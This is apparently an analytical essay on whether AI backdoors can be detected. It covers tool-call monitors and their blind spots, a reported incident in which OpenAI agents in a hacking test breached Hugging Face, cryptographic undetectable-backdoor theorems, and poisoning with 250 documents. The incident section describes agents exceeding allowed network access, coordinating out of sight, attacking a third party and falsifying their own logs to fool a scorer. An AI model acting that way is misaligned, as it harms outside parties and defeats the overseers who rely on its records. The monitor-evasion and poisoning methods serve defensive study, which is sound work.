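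Adding a judge can also make detection worse. The monitor blocks a call only if both stages flag it, so the judge can cancel the classifier's alarms but can't add any. The smallest judge cancelled two correct alarms. In both cases the user had been asking about credentials for the same cloud storage service that the payload used, and the judge treated the theft as part of the task. The judge also did worse at a normal temperature than at zero, catching only 73% of harmful calls and wrongly flagging 29% of legitimate ones.

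The study also gives some evidence that two judges do not fail independently. When the two Qwen judges reviewed every call without the classifier, they wrongly flagged 435 and 505 of the 6,826 legitimate ones, and 113 of these were the same. Independent judges would have shared only about 32 errors (435 × 505 / 6,826), so the overlap was about 3.5 times what independence predicts, although Pallakonda and colleagues stress how small it is. The comparison covers only false alarms because the judges missed too few harmful calls to compare.

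### One payload, 3,181 times

All 3,181 harmful calls contained the same command, so the 100% detection rate measures how consistently the monitor recognises one payload in different conversations, not how many different payloads it would catch. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore give no margin of error.

The classifier reads only the call, so it received the same text each time and gave it the same score, 0.9969 out of 1. In effect, it passed one test. A classifier that recognised only one payload in 20 would have a 5% chance of passing a test with one randomly chosen payload, so the result rules out very little.

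The classifier had never seen this command in training, which is a strength of the test. But about a third of its training examples were critical calls, a category that explicitly includes stealing credentials, so this was a familiar kind of attack. Even so, one legitimate call scored 0.9975, higher than the theft, so no threshold could have caught every harmful call in this test without a false alarm.

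### When harmful calls are rare

In the test, almost one call in three was harmful. Suppose instead that the rate is one in 100,000, and that the monitor catches every harmful call and wrongly flags 1.73% of the others. By Axelsson's formula, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.0173) ≈ 0.0006

This is about 1,730 false alarms for each real one. With GPT-5 nano as the judge, there would be about 670, and with the classifier alone, about 16,350. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

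If a company's agents made 100,000 calls a day and a person checked each alarm for one minute, the checking would take about 29 hours a day. Blocking flagged calls automatically avoids the checking but interrupts the agents. If errors are independent, a task that needs 40 calls has about a 50% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Users who already approve calls without reading them might well turn the monitor off.

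The rate of one in 100,000 is invented and fits an attacker who strikes selectively, as the SolarWinds attackers did. The backdoor in this study would be much easier to notice. Once its trigger date arrived, nearly every request would set off an alarm about the same address, and an operator who grouped alarms by destination would soon see the pattern. But the backdoor would already have stolen the credentials with its first call, unless the monitor had blocked that call.

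### Harm without a suspicious call

Pallakonda and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their results, that a defender who inspects calls can catch a harmful one because "the call has to be emitted to do harm". This is largely right for stolen data. An agent with no other route out can only send a password through a tool, so the theft meets the conditions of effect and visibility. It is less clear that harmful calls meet the condition of distinguishability, because an unrequested upload stands out but other payloads may not.

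The monitor can miss an agent that writes insecure code when triggered, like the models in *Sleeper Agents*. Suppose the user asks for a function, and the agent makes a call that saves it to the right file. The judge checks whether the request warrants the call, and in this case it does. The harm is in a few characters of the code, and neither stage of the monitor checks for it. Slanted advice is even harder to catch, because an agent can recommend the wrong loan or medicine without using a tool.

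An attacker can also disguise data theft as a normal call. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Pei in which backdoored agents leaked users' data through what looked like ordinary searches. Two guardrail programs, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop the leaks.

The recommended monitor has a weakness in how it handles irreversible actions. It rates those on the user's own system that often have a legitimate purpose, such as deleting files or shutting down servers, as warnings, and it lets warnings through without review. The team dropped that review because it could not improve detection in the test, which used only one payload that the classifier rated critical every time. A payload that deleted the user's files might have received only a warning and gone through. Sending warnings to the judge as well would close this gap, but it raised the false-positive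 rate to 4.45%.

An irreversible action also gives the defender only one chance to stop it. Suppose a monitor catches half of all harmful calls. An attacker who steals a little data with one call a day has a 97% chance of being caught within five days, while one who deletes everything in a single call has only a 50% chance of being caught. Denying the agent permission to delete files would prevent the deletion without the need to detect it.

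### The attack on Hugging Face

SilentCall was a laboratory test in which the monitor's verdict took effect at once. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to get passing scores in a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had hidden a backdoor trigger in the models. The case provides a dated record of what monitoring detected and how people responded.

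OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity in the research network | Responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
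| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and repaired it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked it between 11 and 13 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
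| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to link it to its own agents, and announced the link on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). This was much faster than the discovery of XZ or SUNBURST, but the agents also worked much faster. They went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so even a response the next day would have been too late to prevent this.

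OpenAI's report mentions no alert during the attack. The victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company said it had detected the intrusion. But Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), even though it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI made the connection partly by chance. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

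The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and responders correctly identified its source. Visibility was adequate and the alarm was early enough, but the decision that followed failed. Signs of hacking may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability, which would make this partly a failure to distinguish an attack from expected behaviour. Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incidents, who in early July did not know how significant the message board was, although an internal team had seen it in May. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

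OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test, including the automatic review of tool calls that it offers customers. After the incident, it ran this reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are OpenAI's own, and it made them after it knew what to look for. The report gives no false-positive rate for either system.

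An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most serious alerts, and staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the June mistake more directly than a better detector would. Whether staff can follow the rule depends on how many false alarms they get.

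The incident also casts doubt on the records a tool-call monitor reads. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI for the research organisation METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified the records of some tool calls, though only on a small scale.

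OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. The two findings are consistent if OpenAI was describing earlier training runs, or if its monitors read a record other than the transcripts. A monitor that relies on a record the agent can alter doesn't meet Schneider's condition about tampering.

The agents' written reasoning revealed more than their replies would have. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents showed little interest in disguising it, and that they altered their transcripts to mislead the automatic scorer, not human investigators. A monitor that read this reasoning would have found plain statements of intent. But someone who plants a backdoor has a strong reason to train the model not to write such statements.

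## Backdoors that observation cannot reveal: Juniper and the undetectability theorems

On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that a code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Organisations used these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between distant sites. Part of the unauthorised code let an attacker read that traffic without making the device behave unusually, so monitoring the device would not have revealed the backdoor.

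### A random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't guess. A device makes them with a pseudorandom number generator, which keeps a secret internal state and uses it to compute numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can compute all the later numbers, including encryption keys.

ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency had designed. It works with points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying a point Q by a number d is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from Q and the result. Dual EC has two fixed public points, P and Q. With s for the current state and x(·) for the first coordinate of a point, each step computes

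output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that this design has a weakness. Suppose somebody knows the number d for which P = dQ. From one output they can work out the point sQ, and multiplying it by d gives

d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so one output reveals all the later ones. Dual EC leaves out two of the 32 bytes of each coordinate, but the attacker can recover them by trying 65,536 possibilities. As far as anyone has shown publicly, the generator is secure without d.

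Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) reported in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that the attackers changed Q in ScreenOS. A shorter version of their paper, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explains how this exposed VPN traffic. When two devices open a VPN connection, each sends the other a random number called a nonce, usually unencrypted. ScreenOS generated both its nonces and its secret keys with Dual EC. An attacker who recorded a nonce could therefore compute the generator's state, and often the keys needed to decrypt the connection. The researchers confirmed this on a Juniper device by installing a Q for which they knew d. They decrypted connections to three differently configured VPN gateways, using only packets recorded from each connection.

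### More than three years without a symptom

Juniper's own changes had made the attack possible. In October 2008 it released a version of ScreenOS that used Dual EC with its own Q. The company meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. But the second generator's loop shared its counter with another function, which set the counter to its final value before the loop began, so the loop never ran and ScreenOS sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release lengthened nonces from 20 bytes to 32. Recovering the state takes about 26 bytes, so the old length would have blocked the attack. Nobody outside Juniper knows how the company chose its Q, or whether anyone knew the matching d.

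In 2012 somebody changed Juniper's source code to replace this Q with another. They also changed the expected answer in a self-test, so the device still passed. The first release with the new Q came out that August, about three years and four months before the announcement.

Testing the generator's output could not have exposed the change, because numbers made with the new Q look as random as numbers made with the old one to anyone who doesn't know d. The attacker only had to record traffic somewhere on its route and decrypt it on another computer. The payload had an effect, but it failed the visibility condition because that effect occurred where the defender had no monitor. The XZ backdoor also required a private key, but it had to run extra code on the victim's server, and Freund noticed the delay this caused.

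People who could inspect the code missed the problem too. A laboratory certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator never ran. In 2013, after press reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened Dual EC, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS used its own points and the second generator. By then the releases contained the attacker's Q, and the second generator had never worked. Even after the announcement, several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in the routine failed to spot it before Willem Pinckaers did. *on juniper backdoor* (2015) stresses that a small mistake is enough, since accidentally leaking about 30 bytes of raw output makes all the later numbers predictable.

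Juniper's internal review eventually found the change, but the company has refused to explain how it did so. Comparing the new firmware with the previous version would have shown on the first day that Q had changed, but not whether anyone knew the new d. It also could not have shown that Juniper's original Q, which the company's first patch restored, was safe.

The same review found a more conventional backdoor, a fixed password that gave administrator access to anyone who used it. It had been in ScreenOS since April 2013 at the latest. Each use was a login on the device, which a monitor could in principle record and an administrator could question. Anyone who found the password in the code could also use it, whereas finding the attacker's Q doesn't reveal d. Although these logins could be observed, the password also went unreported for at least two years and eight months.

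### Two levels of inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some AI models can contain backdoors that are just as hard to detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows it how to get any application approved with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, and it can then sell approvals.

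The bank wants to know whether its model came from an honest training procedure or a backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues define two levels of undetectability, according to what the bank can inspect:

- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of model apart by sending inputs and reading the answers.
- A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell them apart even with the model's complete description, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the tester may also have the training data.

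For a test A that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, undetectability means that

|Pr[A outputs 1 on a backdoored model] − Pr[A outputs 1 on an honest model]|

is negligible. As the key gets longer, this difference must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of the key length n. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of n. The definition therefore allows a test that tries every key, since for a long key this would take far too long to be useful.

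### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor triggered by a simple checksum. The attacker divides the numbers in the model's input into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits, one for each group. Each bit determines whether its group must contain an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and the backdoor activates only if every group meets its requirement. Changing the sign of one number corrects a group, so the attacker can prepare any input with at most n small changes. An input chosen without knowledge of the string activates the backdoor with probability 2^−n, so random testing has practically no chance of finding it when n = 128.

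Anyone who reads the network can find the secret string, however, so the full construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The attacker puts only the public key in the model. If an input consists of a main part m and some less important digits σ, the backdoored model computes

h̃(m, σ) = the attacker's chosen answer, if σ is a valid signature of m

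h̃(m, σ) = h(m, σ), otherwise

where h is the honest model. In the loan example, m could hold the applicant's income and the approximate amount requested. The company signs m with its private key and tells the applicant to enter the signature in the remaining digits. The application must have enough spare digits to hold a signature, so a real loan form with four short fields would be too small.

This backdoor is black-box undetectable and works on any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on their existence. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help anyone make a new one, because each application needs its own signature.

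A defender who reads the weights may notice that the model contains a signature check, which a loan model without a backdoor wouldn't need. But they still can't find an input that activates the backdoor, because the public key doesn't let them sign anything.

The bank might try to remove the backdoor by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size, so that further training by the usual method has no effect on it. This protects the backdoor, but the bank would notice that nothing changed if it tried to adapt the model to new data.

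### Hiding the backdoor in random weights

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for special kinds of network. Their main example uses random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the input by random weights gᵢ, adds a random offset bᵢ and takes a cosine. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ that combine the units:

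h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The attacker follows this procedure except that they draw the weights gᵢ from a rigged distribution, which has a secret direction k for which gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this reverses the sign of every term and therefore the model's decision.

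To tell the rigged weights from untampered ones, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same lattice problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for networks that use the ReLU function instead of the cosine, relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

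As in the Juniper attack, the attacker replaces random-looking numbers with others that have a hidden structure, and leaves the rest of the system to work as designed.

The backdoor in random Fourier features has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. The key may also give the attacker little power that others lack, since the theorem guarantees only that the backdoor is hidden. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

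### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover many more networks by adding a step after training. They assume that developers obfuscate every model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing its behaviour. They use a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same answers to every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

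Their theorem states that if one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist, any training procedure followed by obfuscation can produce a backdoored network that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The main idea of the proof can be followed in three steps:

1. The backdoored model contains a stored string of 2λ bits, which a pseudorandom generator produced from a secret seed of λ bits. The backdoor activates if part of the input is a seed that produces the same string and another part is a valid signature.
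2. Suppose the model contained a truly random string instead. There are 2^(2λ) possible strings but only 2^λ seeds, so almost certainly no seed would match and the backdoor could never activate. The model would then give the same answers as the honest one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable.
3. No efficient test can tell a truly random string from a pseudorandom one, so the model with the working backdoor is indistinguishable from the honest model too.

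The extension to language models also needs a way to hide a key in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume such a method exists and give the example of deliberate typing errors, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. They don't claim that the language-model backdoor is non-replicable.

They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) confirms that indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical. The comparison is also with an honest model obfuscated in the same way. Developers don't normally release obfuscated models, so a buyer could refuse one because it is obfuscated.

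### Results from 2026

Bogdanov and colleagues remove the need for obfuscation and allow deep networks, but restrict their design. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models don't qualify, because training adjusts their first layer.

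Compression always maps some very different inputs to nearly the same output, but finding a pair of them is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. A dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing a difference z first and then sampling a matrix to suit it. The finished model M then gives almost the same output for x and x + z, for any input x. The attacker could use this to make a doctored image pass for the original. In a small demonstration with pictures of ankle boots, the model's outputs for an original and its altered version were much closer than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of boots.

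The backdoor is hard to detect because honest models also contain such pairs, though the dishonest trainer knows one. A defender with unlimited computing power could find a pair by exhaustive search, but this would not prove that anyone had planted it.

The backdoor is hidden even from a defender with unlimited computing power, though not perfectly. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the distance is 0.1. If half of all models had a backdoor, the best possible test would then be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

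| Construction | Models it covers | Who cannot detect it | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | A tester who can only query the model | One-way functions exist |
| Rigged cosine weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer with random Fourier features | An efficient tester with all the weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
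| Obfuscated backdoor (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks obfuscated after training | An efficient tester with all the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Planted difference (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Any tester, apart from a small advantage | Nothing for the hiding; standard cryptography for the attacker's exclusive power |

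Two papers from May 2026 move closer to the image classifiers that people use. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the sparse-principal-component approach to already-trained classifiers. They say a related method, which hides the backdoor in a model's internal representations, was tested against several defences but lacks the same statistical guarantee. Surviving known defences is weaker evidence than a proof, because a new defence might still work.

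### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it working. ScreenOS could have hashed each nonce before sending it. An attacker who knew d would then have lacked the raw output needed to recover the state, even if nobody else suspected the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues offer a similar defence for models, called smoothing. The bank runs the model on several copies of an application, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the company has hidden a signature in the last digits of the loan amount, the noise scrambles it. The averaged answers are nearly the same for any two inputs that differ by much less than the amount of noise, even if the attacker designed the model.

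Smoothing works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, or encode the signature so that it survives some scrambling. The bank can add more noise, but this makes its ordinary decisions less accurate. It is also unclear how smoothing would help with a sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024, because the year is an ordinary part of the prompt rather than a tiny change to it.

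*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses a method that doesn't depend on the size of the change. In the simplest case, the correct answers follow a linear function f, so that for any r

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To evaluate an input x, the defender picks a random r, asks the suspect model about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the arithmetic wraps around within a finite range, each question looks completely random on its own. Even if a customer submits the attacker's trigger, it therefore almost never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most about once in 500 tries, whichever x the attacker chose. The defender can reduce this error rate by repeating the process and taking the most common answer.

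The paper proves such results when the correct answers are close to a linear, polynomial or other mathematically simple function. It presents them as preliminary evidence and leaves open how many real tasks have the necessary structure. No comparable formula is known for determining a helpful reply to a question.

A client can also prevent the rigged-weights attack by controlling the random numbers used in training. The bank could supply them itself or generate them jointly with several servers, at least one of which must be honest. The company would also have to prove that it used those numbers and followed the agreed training procedure, and producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method suits only a bank that knows exactly how to train the model and needs someone else's computers, because a bank that is paying for expertise has no agreed procedure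 to check.

### When a defender can recognise the trigger

All the undetectability theorems above concern a defender who has a model but no input that activates its backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether the defender can do better at runtime, when the trigger arrives. They set this out as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses the kind of inputs the model will receive and an original function f that answers yes or no to each.
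2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from those inputs.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from it on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to tell which. They can read the function's full description.

The random choice in the second step means the attacker needs a method that works for almost any trigger. Without it, the attacker could choose an "original" function that was already odd and make the "backdoored" one look normal, and the defender would have no basis for telling which was which.

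With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. This number measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of answers. The defender's method is to learn what the function normally does and use that to predict its answer:

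1. Take a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs with the suspect function's answers. The sample is small enough that it probably contains none of the altered answers.
2. Use the sample to predict the answer to the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat with new samples, and raise an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

Suppose V is 100 and the attacker changes one answer in a million. Each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and the proof puts the defender's chance of error at about 3V/200,000, or 0.15%. If the attacker changes one answer in 1,000, each sample has only 200 inputs and the proof guarantees nothing. So the rarity that makes a trigger hard to find by testing helps this defender, because the backdoored function must depart from its normal pattern at a very specific point.

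The general method takes too long to run in practice. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also show that, for decision trees, defence is faster than any such learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 questions or more (1,000/2^30). A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a series this long, so the defender only needs to count the questions and flag any input that needs unusually many.

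Monitoring for rare internal activity can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor that changes the answer to a single input. On random inputs, each part of the formula still receives every possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so a monitor that examined each part separately would find nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. But rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form would expose the backdoor.

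For sufficiently complicated programs, the defender can fail to detect a backdoor even when shown the input that triggers it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient method can defend the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose answers look random and reverses its answer on the trigger, x*. The defender can read the program and see its answer on x*, but cannot efficiently work out what the original answer was.

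This is the most serious of these results for runtime monitoring, but it applies only when nobody can judge whether the answer is correct. If a triggered agent deletes a customer's files, a monitor doesn't need an exact prediction of a clean agent's behaviour to identify the deletion as harmful.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns by itself to cooperate during training and to stop when it detects that training is over. They point out that the trigger is not chosen at random in that case, so their positive results may not carry over. A defence that learns the model's normal behaviour is also less reassuring when a similar learning process produced the deception. However, a developer has the training data and records, which the defender in the game lacks.

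### What the proofs do not establish

Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient scanner can certify every possible model as clean. Their theorems don't establish that the backdoors people plant by ordinary training are hard to find. People sometimes cite the theorems as proof of the broader claim that nobody can detect backdoors in AI models, and Goldwasser and colleagues encourage this reading when they describe detection as impossible under standard assumptions.

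Training a model on poisoned examples leaves traces that the constructions above avoid. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning the data would probably fail to produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can detect its effects. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the usual definition of a backdoor, based on a fixed trigger pattern, does not guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the planted backdoors it was tested on, which is compatible with the theorems because those models were not built to meet the theorems' conditions.

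Some backdoors fall between these cases. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. No efficient search can find an input that activates such a backdoor, even with full access to the weights. However, the design is not fully white-box undetectable, so a defender might learn that something is wrong with the model without seeing the payload.

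The theorems about finished models also don't cover what happens after a backdoor is activated. The bank's model can pass every test before use and still approve an applicant with no income, but an employee who reviews the application can question that decision. If the applicant is borderline, the approval looks like any other, and the bank may learn of the mistake only when the borrower stops paying.

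## Which software defences carry over to models, and whether they fail together

No scanner can certify every model as clean, so companies that use models combine several safeguards, most of which come from software security. Some of these work as well for models as they do for programs, but others depend on properties that trained models lack.

A model consists of code and weights, and Microsoft treats tampering with them as separate threats. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model's files so that it runs when somebody loads the model. Matsuoka cites a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that opened a remote command line for the attacker. Malware scanners and other software defences work against this threat with little adaptation. The weights are harder to protect:

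| Software layer | Counterpart for a model | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Reading the training data and training code | There is far too much data to read, and nobody can read the weights as a program |
| Rebuilding from source | Repeating the training run | It costs much more, and the results may not match exactly |
| Signing | Signing the weights and the files that come with them | It works the same way, but misses what an agent stores later |
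| Testing | Benchmarks, deliberate attacks and trigger scanners | No list of untested branches exists, but an approximate trigger often works |
| Restricted permissions | Limits on an agent's tools, files and network access | Almost nothing |
| Runtime monitoring | Checks on tool calls, written reasoning and activations | There is more to observe, but normal behaviour varies more |
| Recovery | Replacing the model and rebuilding its memory and settings | A hidden rule has more places to survive |

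A programmer can run a set of tests and then list the lines of code that none of them reached. A backdoor's hidden branch would be on that list, though a large program may have many other untested lines. An ordinary dense neural network has no equivalent list for a tester to investigate, because every weight takes part in every answer.

### A backdoor that leaves the source clean

Reading source code helps only if the running program does what the source describes. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can break that link. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that computers run. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each new version needs an older one to compile it. Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, exploited this in three steps:

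1. He changed the compiler's source so that it recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it.
2. He added a second change that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

Anyone who then compiled the clean source got another infected compiler, and the login program kept its secret password. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, a tool for examining machine code, so that it would not show the change.

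The malware on SolarWinds' build machine used a much simpler method to exploit the same gap, so a careful review of Orion's own source could have found nothing wrong.

### Checking one compiler with another

Recompiling the compiler doesn't expose Thompson's attack, because the infected compiler produces an exact copy of itself. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, adds a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, T a compiler from somewhere else, and c(s, X) the program that compiler X produces from s.

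1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. This proves nothing about malice, but it shows that the comparison in the last step can work.
2. Compile s with T to get c(s, T). Its machine code will usually differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as s describes.
3. Use c(s, T) to compile s again, which gives c(s, c(s, T)).
4. Compare this last program with A, bit for bit.

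If A is a faithful translation of s, then A and c(s, T) come from the same source and should produce identical output from identical input. The last program must therefore match A. If A contains a self-copying change that is not in s, the last program will differ from A unless T contains a matching change. T may be slow or contain other malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this result.

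Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof and demonstrates the method on four compilers. They include GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small Lisp compiler with a planted attack.

A match in double-compiling shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read the source. Double-compiling finds backdoors that are in the compiled compiler but not in its source, which a reader would miss.

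### Repeating a training run

A model's training data and code correspond to a program's source code, and training corresponds to compilation. An auditor who repeated the training could in principle discover that somebody had swapped the weights or secretly added training examples.

Part of this is possible with the open Pythia models, whose developers published the training code, intermediate copies of the weights, and the internal state of the optimiser. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used this material to resume the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point. An auditor could repeat the training between two published copies and check whether the later one follows from the earlier one. Repeating only some of these segments takes less computing than repeating the whole run, but it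 can miss tampering. If somebody tampered with one of 100 segments, repeating ten at random has a 10% chance of including it.

Exact comparison is harder for a model than for a compiler. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and small differences can grow over a long training run. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some difference, and an attacker can try to stay within that tolerance. Wheeler's second compilation removes the differences between compilers, but training has no equivalent step to remove the differences between two honest runs with different random seeds. In the SilentCall experiments, changing only the seed greatly changed how reliably a backdoor worked.

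Thompson's attack also has a possible counterpart in training. Developers can use one model to write or select training examples for the next, so a backdoored model might pass on its rule through examples that look harmless. A second, unrelated model could check those examples, as T checks A. But two models without backdoors will often choose different examples, so a difference between their examples would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

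Even a perfect rebuild reproduces any backdoor caused by the published data, so someone has to check the data too. Similarly, everyone who built XZ from the infected archive got the same infected library.

### 250 poisoned documents

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can publish or edit pages. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

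Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

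They found the same pattern when they trained an existing Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

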